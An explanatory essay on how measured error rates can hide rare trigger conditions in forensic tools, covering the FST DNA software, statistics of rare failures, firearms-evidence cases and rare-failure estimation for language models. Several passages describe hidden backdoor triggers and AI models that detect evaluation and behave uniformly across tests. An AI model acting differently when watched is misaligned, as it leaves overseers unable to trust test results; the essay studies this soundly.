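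Both groups of researchers had ties to the dispute. According to materials published by NACDL, an association of defense lawyers, Gasston's co-author John Buckleton created STRmix, the rival program that replaced FST. This might have made him more critical of FST, but the New York laboratory was also now using his program. Matthews's co-authors included Adams, who had found the function while working for the defense, and two lawyers from public defender organizations that had fought FST in court. At a 2022 hearing on FST, Buckleton testified for the prosecution and Matthews for the defense, according to *People v Burrus* (Chun 2023). Both groups found that the effect could go in either direction, and their opposing ties make that finding more credible.

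### Why it stayed hidden

The function went unnoticed even though it ran regularly. FST dropped data from nearly a quarter of the mixtures in its own validation set, whereas the hypothetical program in the first section failed on 1% of mixtures. If casework resembled the validation set and each case involved one mixture, the function would have affected about 320 of the 1,350 cases. The true figure could be quite different, since real evidence varies more and some cases involved several samples. Still, analysts must have encountered trigger inputs regularly for years without being able to recognize them, because a ratio based on 14 locations looks just like one based on 15.

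Validation did not expose the function partly because the laboratory completed its study and obtained state approval before adding it. Rules on revalidating modified software are meant to address this problem, but repeating the study would not necessarily have revealed it. On the samples that Matthews and colleagues tested, the function changed which people received wrong results but barely changed how many did. Someone who scored each version separately would have found 255 wrong exclusions for one and 257 for the other, and 23 wrong inclusions for each.

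The laboratory could detect the function's effects by comparing the two versions' likelihood ratios sample by sample, as it did in its performance check, where two of the twelve samples lost a location. But a difference between two ratios does not show which is better. A laboratory can check a breath tester against a solution with a known alcohol content, but Matthews and colleagues explain that it has no such standard for a likelihood ratio, because even a mixture it made itself has no single correct ratio. Choosing between the two versions therefore requires judging whether discarding the location is statistically sound, and outside experts could not judge this because they did not know the rule existed.

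Whether courts should admit FST evidence remained in dispute after the function was disclosed. In *United States v. Jones*, prosecutors used FST to link Dean Jones to a glove that a robber had dropped outside a Bronx restaurant in December 2012. The program gave a ratio of 1,340, a little above the threshold for "very strong" support. This time the judge knew about the function. At a five-day Daubert hearing, Mitchell explained why the laboratory had added it and said that a performance check had shown the program still worked well and that other experts endorsed the approach. Adams testified that the function made FST unreliable and that determining its true effect required more extensive testing. The judge admitted the evidence in 2018. The appeals court upheld the decision in 2020, finding no abuse of discretion and adding that any error would have been harmless, according to Justia's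 *United States v. Jones* (2020).

According to the appeals court's summary of Mitchell's testimony, allele totals of 97% or more had not occurred during validation. This appears to contradict the finding that 104 validation mixtures met the condition. Mitchell may have meant that no impossible ratio had occurred, and the summary may have conflated the two points. Matthews and colleagues published their count in 2019, after the trial judge had ruled, so he could not have checked the statement against it. The judge did hear that FST had a false positive rate of 0.03%, but that rate came from the original validation study and described a version of the program that the laboratory had withdrawn more than a year before the robbery.

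## What a measured error rate can and cannot rule out

The error rate that the judge heard in *Jones* was out of date. But even an up-to-date error rate is an average, which can hide a small group of inputs on which a tool always fails. Simple arithmetic shows how small that group has to be to go undetected, and how many tests it would take to find it.

### How an average conceals a failure

Let q be the share of inputs that are trigger inputs, e₀ the tool's error rate on ordinary inputs, and e₁ its error rate on trigger inputs. The overall error rate e is then

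e = (1 − q) × e₀ + q × e₁

Suppose that one input in 1,000 is a trigger (q = 0.001), and that the tool gets 0.5% of ordinary inputs wrong and every trigger input wrong (e₁ = 100%). Then

e = 0.999 × 0.005 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.006

or 0.6%. Without the hidden condition it would be 0.5%. In a study of 439 samples, the number of mixtures in the New York laboratory's study, a tester should expect 2.6 errors with the condition and 2.2 without it. Nobody could tell these apart. Even a tester who somehow knew that the ordinary error rate was exactly 0.5% would need about 33,000 samples for an 80% chance of noticing the excess, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

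Counting errors is a crude method. A tester who investigated each error might find the cause much sooner, but only if the study includes an input that triggers the hidden behavior.

### How many tests it takes to meet a trigger

If the n samples in a study are independent random draws, the chance that none of them is a trigger input is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If one input in 1,000 triggers the hidden behavior (q = 0.001), a study of 439 independent samples (n = 439) has about a 64% chance of including no trigger inputs (0.999⁴³⁹). A tester would need about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of including at least one.

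Testers do not normally know q, so statisticians turn the calculation around. Suppose a tool makes no errors in n tests, and let p be its true error rate on samples of that kind. The highest p that would still give the tool a 5% chance of a perfect score is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is close to 3/n. This is the "rule of three". Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety tests of AI models. For 439 tests without an error, the upper bound is 3/439, or about 0.7%. A perfect score is therefore compatible with a tool that fails on one sample in 146. If the tool makes two errors in 439 tests, the bound rises to about 1.4%.

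The 95% confidence level means that a tool with an error rate above the bound would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. The probability that this particular tool's error rate is below the bound is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what we had reason to believe before the study.

The number n must also count independent tests. The New York laboratory made about 500,000 comparisons with non-contributors, but it used only 439 mixtures. FST's undisclosed function depended on the alleles in the mixture and not on the person compared with it, so either every comparison with a given mixture met the condition or none did. The study therefore had only 439 independent tests for finding a condition of this type.

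Kaur gives a standard correction for less extreme cases:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of tests in each group of related tests, and ρ measures how strongly the results within a group are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The New York study had about 1,140 comparisons per mixture. If ρ were only 0.1, its 500,000 comparisons would carry about as much information as 4,400 independent ones. The correction is approximate, but an expert who quotes an error rate from hundreds of thousands of comparisons should be able to say how many separate samples they came from.

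### What a clean study should do to a suspicion

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 5% chance that a tool has a hidden condition affecting one input in 1,000, on which it always fails. To keep the example simple, the tool makes no other errors. The tool then passes 439 random tests without a mistake. If the condition exists, the chance of this result was 64%. If it doesn't exist, the chance was 100%. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the new probability of a hidden condition:

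(0.05 × 0.64) / (0.05 × 0.64 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.033

The judge's suspicion should fall from 5% to 3.3%. If the condition never operates during tests, a clean result was certain either way, so the 64% becomes 100% and the suspicion stays at 5%. The result depends heavily on how common the trigger inputs are:

| Trigger inputs among the test samples | Chance that 439 tests include none | Tests needed for a 95% chance of at least one | A 5% suspicion after 439 clean tests |
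|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 299 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 64% | 2,995 | 3.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96% | 29,956 | 4.8% |
| None | 100% | No number is enough | 5% |

A study of ordinary size that finds no failures is very good evidence against a condition that affects 1% of samples, but almost no evidence against one that affects 0.01%. Kaur finds the same pattern when comparing two possible failure rates. Finding no failures in 520 tests favors a rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1, but favors 0.05% over 0.1% by only about 1.3 to 1.

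If one input reliably produces a wrong answer, that shows the tool can fail, no matter how many other inputs it answers correctly. Those correct answers can only lower the estimate of how often it fails.

### When the calculations no longer apply

The examples so far assume that test samples are drawn at random from the same population as the casework, but in practice they often aren't. If trigger inputs make up 0.1% of test samples but 5% of a laboratory's cases, the tool in the first example has a measured error rate of 0.6% and an error rate of about 5.5% in casework. Testing more samples of the same type would only make the 0.6% estimate more precise. Kaur points out that unless we assume some link between the two populations, a clean test result puts no upper limit on the failure rate in real use.

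Test prompts can differ greatly from what real users write. When Kaur compared two popular sets of AI safety tests with 9,089 messages from real users, the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' messages. This is partly by design, since the tests imitate people trying to misuse a model, and most users aren't trying to do that.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that testing software at the extremes does not show that it works in between, because its failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress. An engineer who has loaded a bridge with 40 tons can trust it with 30, but a genotyping program that handles 100 and 200 picograms of DNA correctly might still contain a branch that goes wrong at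 150. For the same reason, Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability in one environment does not carry over to another.

The calculations also fail if someone can choose the inputs, because the share q depends on how inputs arise and not on the tool alone. A person who knows the trigger and can influence the sample or the settings can make q equal to 1 in any case they choose. The tool will then fail every time, while random testing still gives 0.6%. Few people should have both the inside knowledge and the access to evidence that this requires. An analyst could also raise q unintentionally, for example by trying several settings until the program returns a usable result, if one of those settings is the trigger.

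Finally, a tool may detect that it is being tested. Volkswagen's software reduced the share of trigger inputs in the official test to zero (the last row of the table). Partial detection also makes a test less informative. Suppose one input in 1,000 is a trigger, but the tool detects nine tests out of ten and behaves well on those. The effective share in testing falls to one in 10,000, and the chance that 439 tests reveal nothing rises from 64% to 96%. Kaur notes that a model may also infer that it is under test and then adopt a single policy for the whole evaluation. All its answers would then depend on one decision, so thousands of further tests would add very little information.

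### Experience with aircraft software

Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear plants ran into these limits decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out what it would take to test flight software at NASA's Langley Research Center. They treated the program as a black box, so that testers see only inputs and outputs. If each input has a probability p of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is

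1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Their example is a system that is allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy of it would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

Butler and Finelli also make a conceptual point that matters for courts. Software doesn't wear out. A fault is there from the beginning, and for any given input and internal state the program is either right or wrong. Its failures look random only because its inputs arrive unpredictably. It follows that every fault in a conventional program behaves like a hidden condition until somebody finds it, and that an "error rate" for such a program describes the inputs as much as the program. (Programs that use random numbers in their calculations are a partial exception.)

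Faults become harder to find as testing goes on, because testers tend to meet the common ones first. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.26% as programmers removed the first few bugs. The next three fixes brought it down only to 0.08%. Littlewood and Strigini mention a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of operation.

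Forensic software is easier to test than flight software in some ways. No court demands a failure rate of one in a billion, and Butler and Finelli accept that testing can measure more modest levels of reliability. They also calculate that testing takes far less time when a system receives few inputs and each test is quick. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 16 days. A DNA program is closer to this than to an autopilot, and a computer can easily run 3,000 samples through it.

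Obtaining 3,000 realistic samples with known answers is harder. A laboratory can easily simulate DNA mixtures, but Littlewood and Strigini warn in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that when testers can run as many tests as they like, the weak point becomes the test setup, including how it decides which answers are correct. A simulated mixture contains only the complications its programmer thought of, and a hidden condition may well involve one that nobody thought of.

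If testing can't provide enough confidence, some of it has to come from elsewhere. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. To be much more confident than this, the observer must have had good reasons to trust the program before the test.

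A developer's track record is one possible reason, but it provides less support than one might expect. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other information should put the chance of success next time at

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten successes, the formula gives 11/12, or about 92%. If "success" means a program with no hidden condition, it would be reasonable to suspect an 8% chance that the eleventh program has one, so the 5% in the earlier example isn't excessive. The formula assumes that the new program is similar to the old ones and that somebody checked whether the old ones were successes.

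In the 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini add that evidence of good engineering practice supports a different claim from a test result. It raises the probability that the program has no faults at all, but doesn't show how often the program fails if it has some. An expert who cites careful development as evidence of a low error rate is confusing these two claims.

### Estimating rare failures of language models

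Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale, since a popular model may answer billions of requests a day. A model can also answer the same request differently each time, which adds a second source of chance. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests, such as how to write a deceptive email that gets people to reveal their bank details. When the researchers took only the most predictable response from one model, Llama-3.1-8B, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. A validation study that ran each sample through a language model only once could miss failures in the same way.

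Repeated sampling is expensive. If a failure has probability μ, it takes about 1/μ ordinary runs to see one, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes. Angell and colleagues use a shortcut called importance sampling:

1. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often.
2. They collect answers from the altered model and have another model judge which are harmful.
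3. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. An answer that the alteration made 1,000 times more likely counts as a thousandth of a failure.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate rare failure rates without altering the model. The method repeatedly shifts effort toward partly written answers that seem to be heading for a failure. With 500 samples, it can estimate failure rates of around one in 10,000, and overall it needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing.

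Both estimates apply to particular requests, and small changes in a request can greatly alter the result. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording.

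Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, took another approach in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They estimated how likely each request in a small test set was to produce a bad answer, then extrapolated from the ten riskiest requests to predict the riskiest one in a much larger set. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of their misuse tests. The method assumes that both sets come from the same source and that risk rises fairly smoothly from one request to the next. A backdoor that does nothing until an exact trigger appears might not show that gradual rise.

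The work closest to the problem of hidden conditions tries to estimate how often random inputs will make a model produce a particular output. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used very small models and outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They could check the estimates against earlier researchers' results from more than four billion random inputs per set. Methods that search for triggering inputs often found none for the rarest outputs and so wrongly estimated the probability as zero, which would look like a perfect result in court. The two methods that use the model's internal activity avoided the zeros, but one consistently estimated too high and the other's errors varied more from output to output.

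All these methods require the researchers to specify the failure in advance, or at least recognize it when they see it. This is feasible when the failure is giving instructions for making a poison. It is much harder when a forensic tool reports a likelihood ratio of 3 and 0.5 would have been better, because both are ordinary answers. The methods of Angell and colleagues and of Parulekar and Liu also need access to the model's internals. Defendants usually lack that access, although developers have it.

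### What a proponent can fairly claim

The formula for the overall error rate also gives proponents a good argument. Since q × e₁ is one part of e, it cannot be larger than e. If a study on representative samples measures an error rate of 0.6%, then a hidden condition can be causing wrong answers in at most about six of every 1,000 similar cases, allowing for sampling error. Proponents can make this argument without knowing what the condition is or whether there is one.

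The possibility that a tool fails under some undiscovered, accidental condition is a weak objection on its own. Every method has rare failures, including fingerprint and firearms examination. A judge who excluded any tool that might fail on one input in 1,000 for an undiscovered reason would have to exclude nearly all expert evidence. The objection is much stronger if someone had a motive to plant the condition or could choose the inputs, because the inputs in casework may then be nothing like those in the study.

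The bound also covers only what the study counted as an error. FST's function changed many likelihood ratios while leaving the number of wrong inclusions and exclusions almost the same, so an accurate error rate would not have bounded that effect. The bound alone also can't show whether a tool is good enough. Six false inclusions in 1,000 may be tolerable when the police are only looking for leads, but not when a conviction rests on the result. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which concerns AI agents that carry out long series of tasks, similarly argues that a record without failures bounds risk only when combined with a model of how much harm failures cause. *Daubert* does not provide such a model.

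Proponents who know which features of a sample matter can look for triggers with far fewer tests than they would need if they sampled at random. Suppose that one mixture in 1,000 is a trigger input, and that all the triggers are among the 2% of mixtures that come from five people. One in 20 of those five-person mixtures is then a trigger. A tester who samples only five-person mixtures needs 59 of them for a 95% chance of including at least one trigger, compared with about 3,000 drawn at random from all mixtures.

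Mathematical proof can similarly narrow the search. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling alone takes about three billion runs without a failure. If a proof shows that the program is correct on most inputs, testers only have to sample the rest. If the proof covers 99% of inputs, for example, 3,000 tests without a failure on the other 1% would support a bound of one failure in 100,000, which would otherwise take 300,000 tests. But a proof needs an exact definition of the correct answer. Programmers can supply one for a sorting routine, and can check that a genotyping program follows its own formulas, but a DNA mixture has no single correct likelihood ratio.

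Testing by subgroup also has a practical limit. Even if each of the twenty or more factors that affect genotyping programs had only two levels, there would be over a million combinations, but a public database that Abebe and colleagues suggest using has several hundred mixtures. They acknowledge that requiring tests on too many narrow subgroups would rule out all statistical software. Somebody has to choose which few combinations to test, and they have no reason to choose the one that would reveal a condition nobody suspects.

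## How judges have used error rates in forensic science disputes

Judges have seldom had to apply the error-rate factor to software, but they have dealt for decades with examiners who compare hairs, fingerprints and bullets by eye. As with a closed program, nobody in court can follow the comparison as the examiner makes it.

### The FBI's hair testimony

For many years, FBI examiners compared hairs from crime scenes with suspects' hairs under a microscope and testified about the results. In 2012, after several exonerations in cases that had relied on this evidence, the Justice Department began a review of nearly 3,000 cases. The Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony in at least 90% of Microscopic Hair* gives the results as of April 2015. Examiners had given testimony incriminating the defendant in 268 of the trials reviewed, and in 257 of those (96%) they had made erroneous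 statements. At least 35 of the defendants had been sentenced to death. The reviewers found errors in 33 of those 35 cases, and nine of the 35 defendants had already been executed. According to the joint announcement in the Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015), 26 of 28 analysts had made such errors in testimony or reports.

Wisconsin Watch's *Hair analysis here's how the FBI got it wrong* (2017) explains that the 96% is the share of trials in which an examiner claimed too much, for example by implying that a hair could have come from only one person or by attaching a probability to the match. It is not an error rate for hair comparison, and many of the hairs may really have come from the defendants. The nearest thing to an error rate dates from 2002, when FBI scientists rechecked old comparisons with DNA and found that 11%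 of the hairs that had matched under the microscope came from different people. Many of the trials took place before *Daubert*, so those judges had no particular duty to ask for an error rate. They admitted the evidence even though nobody had one to give them.

### The science advisers' report

The 11% figure appears in PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016). PCAST, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, was a group of leading scientists and engineers who advised President Obama. To establish that a pattern-matching method works at all, which PCAST called foundational validity, studies must show that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. If the method depends on an examiner's judgment, researchers must give many examiners samples of known origin and count their mistakes. Long experience is no substitute,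 because examiners seldom learn whether their casework answers were right.

PCAST also wanted courts to hear the upper 95% confidence bound on the false positive rate (the share of non-matching samples that examiners wrongly call a match), and not just the observed rate. It left inconclusive answers out of the calculation. It accepted three studies as well designed:

| Study | Observed false positive rate | Upper bound |
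|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, FBI | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Fingerprints, Miami-Dade | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Firearms, Ames Laboratory | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 |

PCAST concluded that fingerprint comparison was foundationally valid, but that its false positive rate was likely to be higher than jurors expect. It found bite mark comparison far from valid, because examiners could not even agree consistently on whether an injury was a human bite, and it thought the method was unlikely to become valid.

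Firearms comparison also fell short of PCAST's standard because it had only one good study, even though that study had a lower error rate than the worse of the two fingerprint studies. The standard therefore concerned whether researchers had measured the error rate properly and more than once, and it set no maximum rate.

The FBI (2016) soon responded to the PCAST report, agreeing that forensic science plays a critical role but complaining that PCAST had invented its own criteria and ignored published studies that seemed to meet them. The American Congress of Forensic Science Laboratories (2016) objected that the report portrayed disciplines in everyday use unfavorably. The National District Attorneys Association (2016), representing prosecutors, wrote to the president of its "substantial concern" about the report's logic. In an addendum, PCAST (2017) maintained that only empirical testing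 can establish validity. PCAST seems right about that, but the critics have a stronger case when they say that a required number of studies is a convention and that research with a weaker design still has some value.

### Firearms studies and "inconclusive" answers

A gun leaves marks on the bullets and cartridge cases it fires. Some marks are shared by every gun of the same model, some by guns from the same production run, and some, examiners believe, are unique to a single gun. Under the standard method, from the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE), the examiner compares test shots with the crime scene evidence under a microscope and chooses "identification", "elimination" or one of three grades of "inconclusive". An identification requires "sufficient agreement" between the marks, and each examiner decides how much is sufficient.

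Chief Justice Fader (2023), in *Kobina Ebo Abruquah v. State of Maryland*, reviews the main studies in detail. In the study with the most favorable results, 697 examiners matched bullets to ten gun barrels made one after another. Of more than 10,000 answers, eight were inconclusive and none was wrong. But this was a closed-set study, in which every bullet had a match in the set and the examiners knew it.

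In an open-set study, a sample may have no match in the set. The Ames Laboratory, part of the U.S. Department of Energy, ran the first large study of this kind in 2014. It sent 218 examiners cartridge cases from 25 new handguns of the same model. The examiners wrongly eliminated 4 of 1,090 matching pairs and wrongly identified 22 of 2,180 non-matching pairs as matches, or 1.01%. They called another 735 non-matching pairs, about a third, inconclusive. PCAST excluded those 735 from the total to get its figure of 1 in 66, or 1.5%.

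A second Ames study, finished in 2020, tested 173 examiners on bullets as well. On non-matching bullets they made 0.7% false identifications and 33.8% correct eliminations, and answered "inconclusive" 65.3% of the time. The false positive rate depends almost entirely on what one does with that last group:

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | False positive rate, non-matching bullets |
|---|---|
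| Count them as correct | 0.7% |
| Leave them out | 2.0% |
| Count only the grade closest to "identification" as false matches | 10.1% |
| Count all of them as errors | 66% |

David Faigman, a law school dean who testified for the defense in Abruquah's case, applied the harshest of these methods to matching and non-matching pairs combined. He calculated error rates of 53% for bullets and 44% for cartridge cases, and compared the result to flipping a coin.

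Comparing the examiners to a coin is unfair. Justice Gould, dissenting in the same case, argued that the important question is how far to trust an examiner who declares an identification, according to the Washington Examiner's *Maryland Supreme Court limits gun ballistics evidence in criminal proceedings*. In the second Ames study, examiners identified about 77% of matching bullets and 0.7% of non-matching ones, so an identification was roughly 110 times as likely if the bullets came from the same gun. Inconclusive answers were also informative, since they were about three times as likely if the bullets came from different guns. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, a study of 228 examiners, found the same tendency and concluded that inconclusive answers point toward innocence.

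The argument against counting inconclusive answers as correct is that the examiners knew these answers could not hurt their score. If they used "inconclusive" to avoid hard comparisons, and would have given a definite answer on the same bullets in casework, then 0.7% understates the error rate in casework by an unknown amount. Maria Cuellar, a statistician, says in Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) that a student who answered her test questions that way would not get credit. She and her colleagues reviewed 28 validation studies and judged their flaws serious enough to make them invalid. She says that nobody has measured the true error rate, but does not claim that it is 50%. Alicia Carriquiry, another statistician, agrees that the error rates are unknown but says that firearms examination is not junk science, because the marks are real and better instruments and statistics give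 good results.

### *Abruquah v. State*

In August 2012, someone shot Ivan Aguirre-Herrera five times in the Maryland house he shared with Kobina Abruquah. Police found a Taurus revolver that Abruquah had hidden in the basement ceiling. Scott McVeigh, a police firearms examiner, told the jury without qualification that four bullets and a fragment had at some point been fired from that revolver. The jury convicted Abruquah of murder.

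Maryland later replaced its version of the Frye test with the Daubert factors, and the trial judge had to reconsider the testimony. The judge noted that neither side disputed that researchers had attributed an error rate to firearms identification, and counted the mere existence of a rate in favor of admission.

In June 2023, the Supreme Court of Maryland reversed by four votes to three. It called the low false positive rate "by far the most persuasive piece of evidence" for admission, but was not satisfied that the rate applied to real cases. Several parts of the record troubled Fader and the majority:

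- Examiners who saw the same non-matching bullets a second time put them in the same category only 65% of the time. A different examiner agreed with the first only 31% of the time.
- In casework, a second examiner confirms each identification. A prosecution expert with nearly 50 years in the field could not recall one who had disagreed. The second examiner knows the first one's answer, which may explain it.
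- Examiners correctly identified 89.7% of matching bullets from Beretta pistols but 56.6% of those from Rugers. The record said very little about where a Taurus revolver would fall.

The last of these comes closest to the question in the case. The court could not answer that question for a Taurus from an average over Berettas and Rugers. It could see the difference only because the researchers had recorded which gun fired each bullet.

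The court ruled that McVeigh could say that the marks on the bullets were consistent with Abruquah's revolver, but not, without qualification, that the bullets came from it. Abruquah got a new trial. According to *Maryland Supreme Court Resists "Unqualified" Firearms-toolmark Testimony* (2023), no other state supreme court had gone this far so clearly. The examiners' association, AFTE, published a reply disputing the court's analysis and praising Gould's dissent.

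### What other courts have done

Judges have been more active on firearms than on perhaps any other kind of forensic evidence, according to *Judging Firearms Evidence* (2024), and most of that activity concerns how examiners may word their conclusions. In 2010, for example, Paul Grimm, a federal judge in Maryland, recommended letting an examiner call two items a match as long as the examiner did not say how certain the match was. In 2018, after the PCAST report, he allowed an examiner named McVeigh to say only that the marks were consistent.

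Jurors probably don't notice the difference. Garrett, Scurich and Faigman (2025), in *Ineffectiveness of the "Consistent with" Judicial Limitation on Forensic Firearm Identification Testimony*, argue that this limit doesn't work. Faigman was the defense expert in *Abruquah*, so he is not neutral, although here he is criticizing a remedy that his side won.

Colorado's Court of Appeals reached the opposite result from Maryland's court. It upheld the evidence in Ramon Rodriguez-Ortiz's case because the method had been meaningfully tested and peer reviewed and had a low error rate, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Colorado Supreme Court accepts cases about reliability of gun-to-bullet matching*. Unlike McVeigh, the expert in that case had qualified his opinion. The Colorado Supreme Court (2026) then agreed to decide whether firearm toolmark analysis is admissible at all. The case was still pending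 in late May 2026, according to the ACLU of Colorado's *Alvarado-Vasquez v. People & Rodriguez-Ortiz v. People (Amicus)* (2026).

Oregon has been the strictest. In *State v. Adams*, its Court of Appeals held that the state had not shown the AFTE method to be scientifically valid, and that identifications based on it were inadmissible (Judge Egan, 2025). In one later case, the court decided that admitting such identifications had been a harmless error (Court of Appeals of Oregon, 2025), and in another it ordered a new trial (Court of Appeals of Oregon, 2025).

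Maryland's courts have since read *Abruquah* fairly narrowly. An appeals court approved testimony that a single unknown gun "could not be excluded" as the source of evidence from two crime scenes (Mealey's, *Maryland Firearms Examiner's Testimony Is Admissible Under Abruquah, Court Says*, 2025). In another case, an appeals court refused to require a new trial for a man whose jury had heard the kind of testimony *Abruquah* later barred (Mealey's, *Maryland Appeals Court Finds Abruquah II Toolmark Ruling Doesn't Mandate New Trial*, 2026). His lawyer had known the issue was in dispute.

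The argument has barely started in Canada. Courts there have admitted firearms comparison evidence for nearly 100 years, largely on examiners' own claims about its reliability, according to research by law professor Sara Gordon described in Legal Theory Blog's *Gordon on Gatekeeping Forensic Firearms Evidence in Canada* (2026).

### Examiners who spot the test

All the large firearms studies used volunteers who knew they were taking part. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, the published account of the second Ames study's accuracy results, explains that rules protecting human research subjects made this unavoidable. It also says there is no empirical basis for assuming that volunteers are better than other examiners. Even if they are not, the same examiner can behave differently when they know they are being tested.

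Since December 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center has tested its firearms examiners by slipping mock cases into their ordinary work. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022) report in *Blind testing in firearms* that the first 51 cases produced 570 determinations, none of them unsatisfactory. However, the examiners answered "inconclusive" in 40.3% of the comparisons that had a definite answer, and the laboratory accepted such answers as satisfactory.

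The examiners knew that mock cases were mixed in with real ones. According to Undark, anyone who spotted a mock case won a gift card, and anyone who wrongly reported a real case as a test owed the director a dollar. One examiner recognized a test because the gun smelled too old for the crime it was supposed to have come from. Three of the 11 examiners identified mock cases.

These blinding failures allowed an unplanned comparison between examiners who realized they were being tested and those who did not. *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025), by the psychologist Nicholas Scurich and members of the Houston laboratory, reports that those who realized it were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive". If this is a general habit, open tests make examiners look more accurate than they are in casework, because in open tests examiners presumably avoid the comparisons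 they would be most likely to get wrong. The cognitive scientist Itiel Dror wrote that the data refute the whole enterprise of black-box studies as run so far.

That conclusion goes too far, because the evidence comes from 11 people in one laboratory. The examiners who spotted a test may have done so because the sample was odd, and odd samples may be harder to judge. Critics also say the paper omits context and compares unlike things, and by March 2026 the journal had opened an investigation into it. The laboratory's director, Peter Stout, sees a real difference in the data but doubts that it applies to the roughly 900 examiners nationwide.

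Other evidence, also weak, suggests a gap. In *Surveying practicing firearm examiners*, examiners estimated that about 20% of their casework was inconclusive, compared with more than 50% in some open studies. But these examiners were volunteers reporting from memory, and the inconclusive rate in Houston's mostly blind cases was twice their estimate.

The blind program also provides the best evidence in the examiners' favor. If open tests had been hiding many false matches, some should have turned up in Houston, and none did. But 51 cases without an error are still compatible with an error rate of about one in 17. Stout's staff also struggle to make bullets that look as if they went through a person and hit a wall. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* argues that programs like Houston's, which covers six disciplines, could eventually supply the error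 rates that *Daubert* calls for. That would take many laboratories and quite a few years.

### The drug dog in *Florida v. Harris*

In a case about a drug-detection dog, the U.S. Supreme Court directly considered whether success in controlled tests is enough to show reliability. In 2006, a Florida officer stopped Clayton Harris's truck, and the dog, a German shepherd named Aldo, alerted at the door handle. The officer searched the truck and found ingredients for making methamphetamine, none of which Aldo was trained to detect. While Harris was out on bail, the officer stopped him again. Aldo alerted again, but the search turned up nothing of interest.

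Florida's highest court held that to justify a search based on a drug-detection dog's alert, prosecutors had to produce the dog's field records, including how often it had alerted when no drugs were found. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that if a genuine organization has certified a dog after testing it in a controlled setting, a court may presume that the dog's alert justifies a search, unless the defendant offers evidence to the contrary. Justice Kagan reasoned that controlled tests are a better guide than field records because the tester knows where the drugs are. In the field, nobody finds out about the drugs a dog misses, and an apparent false alarm may be a response to drugs that were there earlier.

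This is a good argument for testing on known samples, and PCAST made much the same one. But it supports the claim that controlled tests measure something accurately, not that a dog behaves the same way at the roadside, where the handler may already suspect the driver and unintentionally cue the dog. The Court recognized this problem and left the defendant to raise it, along with the possibility that the dog was working in unfamiliar conditions. A defendant who doesn't know which conditions matter can't do much with that opportunity. In Canada, too, Gordon's research suggests that sniffer dogs are far less reliable than many people presume (Loriggio, 2026, *Some common forensics techniques aren't as reliable as courts presume*).

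*Harris* concerned probable cause to search, a much lower standard than Rule 702, and it does not bind a judge deciding whether to admit a program's output. A proponent could still apply its reasoning to a tool that has passed a respected laboratory's validation study.

### What this record suggests about AI tools

A judge who sees a low published error rate for an AI tool will probably let the jury hear its results. The judges who resisted firearms evidence had unusually good information, including two national scientific reports and large studies that broke down their results. Those in Maryland also had five days of hearings. Examiners had been matching bullets for about a century before most of this information existed. A new AI tool may reach court with little more than its developer's own tests.

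Judges who doubt a forensic method are more likely to make the expert state the conclusion less strongly than to exclude the evidence. This makes sense when the method is somewhat less certain than its practitioners believe. It works poorly for an AI tool with a hidden condition, because the weaker wording is unnecessary on ordinary inputs, and on inputs that trigger the condition the court still hears a wrong answer.

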